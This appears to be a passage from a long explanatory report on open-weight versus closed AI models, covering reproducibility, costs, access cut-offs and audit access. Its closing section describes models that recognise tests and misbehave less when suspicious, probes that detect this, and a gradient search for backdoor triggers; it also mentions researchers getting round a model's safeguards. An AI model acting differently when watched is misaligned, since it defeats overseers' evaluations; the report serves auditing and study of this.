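| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only if the provider also supplies the missing information | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from the model's internals | No | Sometimes; some questions need the training data or code |

As far as Michaelov and colleagues know, no provider fully meets even the versioning condition, which requires a provider to let users name an exact version, keep that version available for a reasonable period, and give outsiders grounds to believe that it has not changed. Dated versions partly meet this condition and are a real improvement on a product name alone, but researchers still depend on the company's word that a version has not changed and on its timetable for retiring models.

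### The prime-number test of GPT-4

In the best-known case of a changing model, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of a series of numbers was prime. In the first version of the paper, which used 500 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described this as a complete reversal in apparent accuracy, and many people took it as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

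All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a July 2023 reply from AI as Normal Technology, repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. On a test made up only of primes, this change looks like a severe loss of ability. The reply distinguished a model's capabilities, which come from its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust with cheaper fine-tuning. It concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed and that the original paper contained no evidence of lost capability.

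Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, so a model that called every number prime would score only 50%. GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. The March score is weak evidence that GPT-4 had ever been able to test for primes, because a model could score about 84% by spotting the numbers that are even or end in 5 and calling every other number prime. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. The critics' reply left out any number with a factor below 30 so that a glance at the last digit wouldn't help. In one of its answers from March, GPT-4 stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, although 3 × 1,441 is 4,323.

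The revised paper does show a large change in how GPT-4 responded to instructions. Its average answer to the prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters to four, because the June version did not work step by step when asked to. On a counting task that the reply did not cover, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the model again showed almost no working. This drop is harder to explain as a new way of guessing. It could still be a change in behaviour rather than in ability, since the model might be able to solve the problems if it wrote out its working.

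The distinction is little help to anyone trying to reproduce a result. If a team had published GPT-4's March score under the name "GPT-4", nobody using "GPT-4" in June could have matched it. Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions only because OpenAI still offered both, and according to the reply, the company kept such snapshots for just a few months. The two versions of GPT-3.5 in the same study are no longer available, according to Michaelov and colleagues. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' responses, so others can reanalyse those responses, but they can't put new questions to those versions of GPT-3.5.

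### What happens when researchers check published work

Software engineering researchers use language models heavily and often publish their code, which makes their field a useful one to examine. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 for defects that would make the work harder to repeat. Only 13.3% of the papers had none. The most common defects were access or legal restrictions (35.9%), missing or unusable code (35.5%) and missing version information for models, data or software (32.2%). Missing version information has become more common, rising from none of the seven papers from 2020 to 40.8% of the 169 papers from 2025. Some conferences award badges to papers whose materials pass a review, but half of the 34 badged papers from 2025 still had incomplete version information.

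Siddiq and colleagues counted reliance on a proprietary API as an access restriction, so part of the 35.9% reflects only the use of closed models. They judged papers by what the researchers had published and did not rerun the experiments.

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun published software engineering studies that used commercial LLMs. They started with 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. The team repeated each of the five up to 30 times, or until it had spent $500, and checked whether the published figures fell within the range of its own results. It partly reproduced two of the studies and could not reproduce the other three.

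The largest discrepancy was in a study of translating programs from one language to another. The original paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but Angermeir and colleagues never got above 56% in 15 reruns. The paper had not specified which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues used the June 2023 version. They can't tell whether the gap comes from the version, some other difference in the set-up, or a mistake in the original. Most results were reproduced for a study of software that sorts computer logs, where 25 of 32 published figures fell within the range of the reruns and most of the others were close to it.

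Closed models caused only some of the reproducibility problems. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data and another 15 with materials too incomplete to use, and using an open-weight model would not have made any of those reproducible. Missing files and unstated software versions also prevented the reproduction of many of the 18 candidates. Retired models affected at least four of them, and Angermeir and colleagues identify model retirement as the only obstacle specific to commercial models. It is also the only one that effort can't overcome, because researchers can rewrite a missing script but can't recreate a model that OpenAI has withdrawn.

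The study can't show that research with open-weight models can be reproduced more often, because it excluded every paper that didn't use OpenAI's models. It also doesn't establish whether dated model versions stay the same while they are on sale. OpenAI promises that they do, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how well it keeps this promise in practice.

### Why fixed weights can give different answers

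A downloaded model's weights can't change unless its owner changes them. Its answers to the same prompt still often differ because computers round numbers as they add them. This happens even at temperature 0, the setting at which the software always picks the most probable token.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order can still change the result. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common for language models, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 comes to about 1.008 if the computer adds the two small numbers first, and to exactly 1 if it doesn't.

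Running a language model involves an enormous number of such sums, and the chip splits many of them among its processing cores. How it splits them can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests it handles together. Each core can compute a whole sum when there are many requests, but when there are few, the software may cut each sum into pieces to keep all the cores busy, which changes the order of addition. The results differ slightly, and if two tokens have almost equal probabilities, the difference can change which one the model chooses and therefore the text on which every later token is based.

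Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies batch size as the main reason a hosted model gives different answers to the same prompt. Batch size varies with the number of other people using the service at that moment. A language model's ordinary calculations give identical results when repeated on the same machine with the same batch, so the main cause is not cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought.

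To show the effect, the company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on an open-weight Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. It got 80 different replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The modified software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, and the best modified version took 42.

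Differences between runs of the same model are harmless for most findings, but they matter more when a test is short and the model writes long chains of reasoning. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open-weight models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of nine percentage points, or nearly three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only one point. When they did all the calculations in a 32-bit format, which rounds numbers far less, the variation on the 30 problems disappeared.

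An improvement reported from one run on a small test could therefore be only rounding error. Yuan and colleagues recommend running the model many times with some randomness and reporting the average with error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic if there is only one run. Users of closed models can average many runs, but they can't switch to 32-bit arithmetic because the provider controls that setting.

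Even with these fixes, a model can give different results on different types of chip. Manufacturers' software uses a different order of addition for each type, and some chips' circuits for multiplying matrices round in undocumented ways. The Thinking Machines method gives consistent results on one type of chip but not across types. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested a method from Yuan and colleagues that stores weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. They ran seven sample multiplications on three types of Nvidia chip, and none gave identical results on all three, though the differences were at most about five millionths of the size of the output. They then wrote software that sets the order of addition from the size of the problem alone and avoids the undocumented circuits, and all seven multiplications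 matched to the last bit. The software covers the layers that do most of a model's arithmetic but leaves out others, so it doesn't yet guarantee identical text from every chip.

The date can also change a model's answers, because one Llama model's standard template inserts today's date into the prompt. When a test ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts got different answers on different chips, but the answers matched once the date was held constant. A researcher could easily have mistaken this for a hardware fault.

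### Hosts that serve a different version

Few universities can run a model with 2.8 trillion weights, so many researchers pay a hosting company to do it. Evidence from hosts suggests that these services do not fully resolve the versioning problem, although Michaelov and colleagues write that they do.

Hosts often store a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory and speed up replies. This is called quantization, and it changes the weights slightly. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and found that scores on a mathematics competition ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. The six versions in an 8-bit format scored nine points lower, on average, than the 13 in a 16-bit format. The hosts had labelled the 8-bit versions with names such as "Turbo", "Fast" or "FP8", so researchers who know what these labels mean can avoid those versions. If a paper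 reports only "gpt-oss-120b", readers can't tell which version was used.

Some errors are accidental. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports frequent complaints about odd test scores for its Kimi K2 Thinking model. Many came from wrong settings for choosing tokens, so Moonshot enforced the correct ones on its own API. It then found further differences between its API and other companies' versions, and after testing various hosts it concluded that such differences were widespread. Moonshot has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells access to the same models, but the results from Gao and colleagues also support it.

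Running the model oneself doesn't remove every such problem. vLLM is a popular program for running downloaded models. Its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises using copies of Kimi K2 with an updated chat template, the file that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects. A team that downloaded the model before that update could get different results from a team that downloaded it afterward, even though the weights are identical.

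Open-weight models can lose some of their advantage in reproducibility when researchers run them through APIs. In *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) chose four open-weight models so that others could replicate the work, then collected 35,880 answers through APIs. The host of the Qwen model used a reduced-precision version. A few early requests to Llama went to one host before Hung moved the rest to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies. For Mistral, Hung used an address ending in "latest", which the company can point to a newer model at any time. The paper discloses these details, and anyone can still download the weights and repeat the questions, but they can't recreate the exact systems that gave the original answers.

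Open weights make it easier to catch a host that has altered a model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds no software method that works in every case against a host determined to hide a substitution. But comparing output probabilities can reliably reveal even reduced precision if the auditor has a genuine copy of the model to compare against. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a copy of an open-weight model, while only the provider and companies it has given the weights to have a copy of a closed one.

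### Rebuilding a model from scratch

Researchers can't reconstruct the full training process from a model's weights, and most prominent open-weight releases leave out the training data. This limits even researchers who don't want to train a model, because they can't search the data for exam questions the model may have seen.

Other questions need new training runs. For example, testing whether computer code in the training data makes a model better at logic would normally mean training it once with the code and once without.

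Michaelov and colleagues list Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM among the most open models available, partly because their developers published checkpoints. Apertus, from the Swiss public consortium that Mozilla describes, is also fully open. Checkpoints let researchers find the stage of training at which an ability appeared and check what data the model had been trained on by then. Researchers can also train the same model several times from different random starting points, which helps to separate the effect of a method from chance variation between runs.

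Even with all the materials, a rebuilt model is unlikely to have exactly the same weights as the original, because rounding differences also affect training. The realistic aim is a model that behaves equivalently. The cost of computing is a larger obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. One Nvidia H100 chip, running at a typical 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 460 years for that, and a thousand chips would need five and a half months. If everything were published for models of this size, many people could inspect how they were trained, but very few could repeat the training. Fully open models are most useful for experiments at smaller scale, and a finding about how OLMo learned may not hold for a model many times larger.

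### When a closed model is good enough

Some research doesn't depend on being able to run the model again. If a closed model writes a mathematical proof, other people can check the proof even if the model is no longer available. A single success also shows that an AI system can do a task, which gives researchers a target for more open models. Similarly, one conversation in which a product gives dangerous medical advice shows that this can happen.

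Closed models are also the right subject for much research on how AI affects people, because hundreds of millions of people use products such as ChatGPT. A psychologist studying whether chatbots change users' political opinions will learn more from one of these products than from a research model with fully documented training, even if the product changes next month.

Outside these cases, Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model if they can, and say that better reported performance is not generally a good enough reason to prefer a closed one. This is sound advice for studies of how a particular model works, but it is too strict for questions about the frontier. A government that wants to know how well the best available AI can break into computer networks has to test that AI, and in December 2026 it is closed. The result will go out of date, but it is useful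 while the model is in service. General findings can also remain well supported after a model is withdrawn, for example if the same weakness appears in closed models from several companies and again in their successors.

Researchers who use closed models can make their work more reproducible by requesting a dated version, reporting it along with the dates of the experiment and all the settings, and publishing every prompt and answer, as Chen and colleagues did. Michaelov and colleagues also want them to explain why the study needs a closed model and to limit their conclusions to what it can support, and they consider failure to do so a valid reason for a journal to reject the paper. Running the same experiment on an open-weight model as well would give later teams a version they can rerun after the provider retires the closed model.

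## Who gains access when weights are published

Advocates of open weights often say that publishing a model "democratises" AI. Companies use that word for four different goals, which Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, set apart:

- **Use:** more people can use AI systems.
- **Development:** more people can help to design, build and adapt them.
- **Profits:** the money AI earns reaches people beyond the companies that build it.
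- **Governance:** more people have influence over how AI is built, used, shared and regulated.

A company can pursue one of these goals and neglect the rest. A free chat app lets more people use a model, but they can't change it and have no say in how the company runs it. People can also benefit from a model they can't access. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI that discovers drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running such a system, and an attacker could use it to find new poisons. If only approved researchers ran it, everyone could still have the medicines.

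### What it costs to use an open-weight model

People usually use very large open-weight models through an API, paying the developer or a hosting company per token, as they would with a closed model. *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), by the billing software company Solvimon, lists prices as of 25 November. The last column below shows what the hospital would pay to process its ten thousand discharge letters, assuming 1,000 tokens for each letter and 500 for each explanation.

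| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 10,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $280.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $280.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4.00 | $20.00 | $140.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2.00 | $10.00 | $70.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | $70.00 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | $0.70 | $2.10 | $17.50 |
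| DeepSeek V4 Pro (off-peak) | Open | $0.66 | $1.98 | $16.50 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a quarter as much as the leading closed models, but the same as GPT-6.2 Sol. Mistral Large 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are much cheaper than both. However, OpenAI's *Flagship models* also lists a small closed model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.05 and $0.25 on a discounted tariff that the company is winding down. At those rates the letters would cost $1.75, so a hospital that only wants the lowest bill has no particular reason to choose open weights.

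Prices per token can also be misleading because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Solvimon reports that recent Claude models use about 30% more tokens for the same text, which would raise the Fable 5.2 bill to about $364. Kimi K3 writes out its reasoning on every request. At launch, comparable tasks cost 50 to 70% more on it than on GPT-5.6, despite similar prices per token. If Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each letter, the bill would rise from $70 to $270.

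Published weights can still push prices down, because any company with enough hardware can offer the same model. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, according to Mozilla. Its customers could look for another host with the same weights, whereas customers of a closed model usually have to change models to avoid a price rise. Solvimon points out that an open-weight model needs as much computing power as a closed one of similar size, so this competition reduces the provider's margin but not the cost of running the model.

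It is harder to tell whether open weights make closed models cheaper. In the months after Kimi K3's launch in July, Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5 and priced Opus 5.5 at 20% less than its predecessor. OpenAI cut the input price of its Sol models from $5 to $2 in the same period. Anthropic also dropped a plan to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thinks competition forced that change, mostly from GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, and perhaps to a lesser extent from Kimi K3.

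### Usage on OpenRouter

Developers who can switch models easily often choose open-weight ones. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly text requests on 3 August, after Google led for 51 weeks.

Mozilla, which compiled these figures, warns that they cover only requests that pass through OpenRouter. They leave out closed models used through apps such as ChatGPT or bought directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and open-weight models that organisations run themselves. The figures therefore undercount the use of both, but probably undercount closed models more, since hundreds of millions of people use the apps.

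The technology news site Dataconomy reports that promotional giveaways by developer tools have inflated token counts, and that programming grew from 11% to more than half of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025. The rankings are good evidence of what programmers use when they pay by the token and compare models, but not of which models most people use.

A developer who uses DeepSeek through OpenRouter has only black-box access, the same kind that OpenAI sells. To get more access, the developer has to run the model themselves.

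### The machines a very large model needs

The memory that a model's weights take up is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

*Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of the model, confirms that it has 2.8 trillion weights. They would fill 5.6 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits each, or 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, so nobody needs the larger version. The download is 1.56 TB, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is about 4.5 bits per weight. The format also stores some scaling numbers, and developers commonly keep a few sensitive parts of a model at higher precision.

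A model can answer at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of specialised AI chips. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes (GB) and its newer B300 has 288 GB.

| Version of Kimi K3 | Memory for the weights | H200 chips | B300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 5.6 TB | 40 | 20 |
| Exactly 4 bits per weight | 1.4 TB | 10 | 5 |
| The published files | 1.56 TB | 12 | 6 |
| 2.5 bits per weight | 0.88 TB | 7 | 4 |

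These are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Servers of this type usually hold eight chips. Eight B300s have 2.3 TB, enough for the published files with room to spare, and Moonshot's page lists a Dell server with B300s as compatible. Eight H200s have only 1.13 TB. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* fits the model onto such a server by storing most of its weights in 2.5 bits each. But heavier rounding can make a model's answers worse, as it did for some hosted copies of gpt-oss-120b.

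For each token, the software picks 16 of the model's 896 "experts" (blocks of weights), and in all it uses 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights. This greatly reduces calculation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts.

A hospital that sent its ten thousand letters to Moonshot every night would pay about $25,600 a year at the basic rate, far less than an eight-chip server costs. It might still buy the server to keep patients' letters in the building. Without that privacy concern, running Kimi K3 privately makes financial sense only for organisations that keep the server busy.

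Smaller models can run on consumer devices but are less capable. The version of Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion weights needs 13.5 GB at 4 bits, and Willison (2026) runs it on a laptop. A model with 4 billion weights needs 2 GB, which fits on a modern phone. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored ten points below the top score, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below it. People who can afford only one chip are therefore further behind the frontier than the three months measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

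### From trying a model to relying on it

Many developers who try open models don't use them in production, meaning in a service that real users depend on. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData worked with Mozilla to survey 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, including 50% who used both. Of those using open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models.

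This 12-point gap applies to people who had already chosen each kind of model. Multiplying the adoption rate by the production rate gives about 40% of all respondents running an open model in production and about 45% running a closed one. The gap among all respondents is only about five points because more developers use open models than closed ones.

In Mozilla's breakdown, developers named several practical obstacles to using open models more often than poor performance. The cost of infrastructure or computing was named by 27%, security, privacy or compliance by 26%, maintenance by 24%, and the difficulty of deployment by 23%, while 17% complained that the models weren't good enough. Developers who had given up on open models were more likely than current users to name operational problems, but about equally likely to name cost and compliance.

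According to Mozilla, developers in every region name the same obstacles, but at quite different rates. In South Asia, 39% named security, privacy or compliance and 31% named a lack of specialised support, compared with 27% and 16% in North America. Developers who can't find anyone to help them run a model benefit less from being able to download it for free.

The share of closed-model users who have reached production rises from 54% in small businesses to 73% in large enterprises, but for open models it rises only from 53% to 57%. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the barrier, large companies would do better with open models too, so the problem must be a lack of tools for hosting, updating and managing them. That is plausible, but large companies may also prefer closed services for what they offer. Mozilla notes that closed providers include security certification and support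 for US health-privacy rules as standard. In these figures, a company that experiments with an open model and then buys a closed one counts as a failure for open models, even if it got what it wanted from both.

### Adapting models to a language or a place

A company that sells access to a model has little reason to improve it for a language that few customers speak. Te reo Māori, the indigenous language of New Zealand, has almost no commercial market, so a broadcaster in the far north of the country has been building speech models for it. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. A hosted model, open or closed, could not do this because it needs a connection.

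Governments build on published weights at a larger scale. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Singapore's national AI programme uses Alibaba's Qwen as a base. It also lists regional models such as SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, UlizaLlama in Africa and Latam-GPT in Latin America. Singapore avoids most of the cost of training by starting from Qwen, but inherits Alibaba's decisions about what the original model learned.

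Someone who downloads a model may not be able to find out what those decisions were. Nvidia lists the size of Kimi K3's training data, and the methods used to collect and label it, as undisclosed. Users had no part in making the model. They can fine-tune it, but for a model this large that takes even more hardware than running it. By contrast, Seger and colleagues describe how more than 1,000 volunteers, with funding from the French government, spent a year developing BLOOM, which handles 46 languages. By the number of people who took part in development, BLOOM was more democratic than Kimi K3, although its licence is more restrictive.

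Developers of closed models can also let customers adapt them, but the developers can change the terms. OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service but has closed it to new users. Existing users can keep training for some months, and their fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base models.

### When a company or a government cuts off access

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers, including Americans. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access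 After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It also says that researchers at Amazon prompted the order by finding a way round Fable 5's safeguards and using the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that older and weaker models could find the same flaws. That claim serves Anthropic's interests, though the company named the models it had tested. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

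The suspension did limited practical damage because it lasted less than three weeks and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But customers had no warning, and a hospital in Lyon or Nairobi had nobody to appeal to. RUSI concludes that the US government can cut off users in allied countries from a frontier model overnight, and expects other governments to rely more on open weights and national models as a result.

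An order like this could not have switched off copies of an open-weight model on the hospital's own servers. It could have applied to a company hosting the model for others, so a customer who uses open weights through an American API is only partly protected, but can move to a host in another country and keep the same model.

Companies, including developers of open-weight models, also end access for ordinary business reasons. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* states that the company plans to retire all its hosted K2 models by the end of December 2026. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them, and other companies can keep hosting the models if they find it worthwhile. When OpenAI retires a closed model, its customers have neither option.

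Paying customers of a closed model don't always get its full capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the company's safeguards pass many biology and cybersecurity questions to less capable models, and that researchers and security teams can apply for fuller access. These limits affect ordinary work too. When Moonshot ran an in-house set of 80 coding tasks, some of them about security or safety, Fable 5 fell back to another model on 13 and refused one. People who download Kimi K3 don't have to apply for access, whatever their reasons.

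### Who earns the money

The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* allows anyone to use, modify and sell the model, including in products built on it, but sets conditions for large businesses. If a company sells access to language models and its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over 12 months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Organisations that use the model only internally are exempt from both rules.

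According to Willison, the earlier K2 licence added only the rule about displaying the name. The newer terms let small firms build businesses on the model while Moonshot keeps a claim on the income of its largest potential competitors. They also weaken price competition between hosts, because the companies with the most hardware need Moonshot's agreement.

Seger and colleagues use "sharing profits" more broadly, to cover taxes, payments to people whose work went into the training data, and the proposed Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would bind themselves to give away part of any extremely large profits, for example those above 1% of the world's economic output. Publishing weights creates no such obligation. It lowers prices for some customers and gives some companies a free component for their products, but neither necessarily helps a translator who has lost work to AI.

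### Whether published weights spread power

Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-model company Stability AI, defended its open releases by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". He also argued that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam, so they should be able to build AI for themselves. Seger and colleagues also worry about unchecked companies. They compare AI developers under commercial pressure with BP, whose cost-cutting contributed to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

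Publishing weights takes some power away from the developer. Moonshot can't raise the price of the copy on the hospital's server, alter it or take it back, and neither can the Chinese or American government. The June suspension shows that this protection is worth having. People who never download the weights also benefit, because a provider has more reason to treat customers well if they can leave.

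A downloaded model becomes outdated, and its owner depends on someone else for a newer one. Programmers who dislike the direction of an open-source software project can copy the code and continue without the original team. Kimi's users can fine-tune the last published version, but few could afford to train its successor. New open-weight models of the largest size would stop appearing if the few companies that train them stopped publishing the weights. Meta and Alibaba have already withheld the weights of some models.

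The OpenRouter rankings suggest that open weights have mostly moved power from American companies to Chinese ones. RUSI sees this as an opportunity for Chinese soft power, especially in countries that feel shut out by the United States. Even so, a country with two possible suppliers is in a stronger position than a country with one, and more so if it can keep the second supplier's model weights. This gain in independence goes first to governments and companies that can afford the hardware to run the models.

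Downloading a model gives people no say in its design. Moonshot alone chose what Kimi K3 would learn, how it would behave and whether to publish it. Publication also affects people who never use the model, such as the victims of an attacker who does. Seger and colleagues note that Mostaque was defending a way of dispersing control over AI, not commenting on who should make such a consequential decision or how.

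They conclude that governance should take priority over the other three goals. If the people affected by a model would prefer to restrict it, restricting it is the democratic choice, just as democracies restrict some medicines and regulate hazardous laboratories. They suggest saying "broad accessibility" when a speaker only means that everyone can have something. Their argument is persuasive about wording, but it offers little practical guidance until someone has asked the public. It also doesn't justify leaving the decision to a closed developer, which has no more of a mandate than Moonshot.

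There are several ways to involve the public. Legislatures can set rules, but a national legislature's rules apply only within its own country. Open consultations attract volunteers, who may not resemble the population. Seger and colleagues see more promise in assemblies whose members are chosen by lottery as a representative sample and who hear from experts before deciding. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) count two public consultations, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, as initial steps. Meta has published the weights of many models and Anthropic keeps Claude closed, so a company can consult the public whether or not it publishes weights. Both companies chose to hold these consultations, though, and could choose not to hold more.

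The Māori speech models come closer to self-government than either open-weight or closed frontier models. The communities that supplied the recordings keep control of them by limiting what outsiders may take.

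## What outside researchers and auditors can examine

Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine it without asking its developer. The developer of a closed model can also let outsiders examine it, but decides who they are, what they see and how long they have. Which arrangement allows better scrutiny depends on the question. Outsiders can show that a model gives dangerous medical advice from its answers alone, but they may need to see its internal calculations to find out why. To find out whether the developer knew, they need the developer's records, which don't come with a downloaded model.

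### What each level of access reveals

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. It lets an auditor see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible token. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate category, outside-the-box access, for information about how a developer built, tested and deployed the model.

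| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input | Run standard tests and search for harmful replies by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Use the probabilities to guide that search |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | Trace how the model reaches a reply, build stronger attacks, and fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities |
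| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Trace a fault to the data or to a decision the developer made |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. Gradients measure how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly.

Gradients help with searches that are impractical by trial and error. Suppose a model has a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a secret phrase appears and then gives harmful advice. If the phrase is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible phrases. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 32,000 years. With gradients, an auditor can start from any phrase, calculate which changes would make harmful advice more likely, and search in that direction, though the search may still fail.

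Companies have resisted this kind of inspection. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better checks than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google's argument has some merit for source code, which reveals little about a language model without the weights, but it doesn't apply to the weights.

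A researcher who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets white-box access and very little outside-the-box access. A fully open model such as OLMo offers both.

### Models that notice they are being tested

Auditors can determine whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it only if they have white-box access. If the model's reasoning includes "this looks like a test", anyone who can read the reasoning can see that the model recognised it. If the reasoning doesn't mention a test, an auditor could ask the model, but its answer might be false.

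With white-box access, researchers can look for the suspicion in the activations. In a simple version of the method, they run the model on many prompts that resemble tests and many that resemble ordinary use. For each prompt they record the activations at one stage of the calculation as a list of numbers, *h*. They then compute

*v* = average *h* on test-like prompts − average *h* on ordinary prompts

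For a new prompt, a high value of *v* · *h* (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) suggests that the model is treating the prompt as a test. Researchers call such a detector a probe. They can also subtract the part of *h* that points along *v*,

*h*′ = *h* − ((*v* · *h*) / (*v* · *v*)) *v*

and let the model continue from *h*′. If it then behaves worse, the suspicion was probably holding it back. This second step matters because a probe alone may be detecting something else, such as stilted wording that happens to be common in tests.

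Anthropic has used more elaborate versions of both steps on its own models. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time, while probes and a tool that translates activations into words detected unspoken awareness of testing 6.5% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

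Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. It weakens black-box results in a way that more testing cannot repair. In a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Imagine a model that suspects a test that often, misbehaves in 1% of cases when it is suspicious, and misbehaves in 5% when it isn't. The measured rate would be

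0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 5% = 1.16%

If the model is rarely suspicious in real use, the true rate is close to 5%. Running ten times as many tests would only make the 1.16% estimate more precise.

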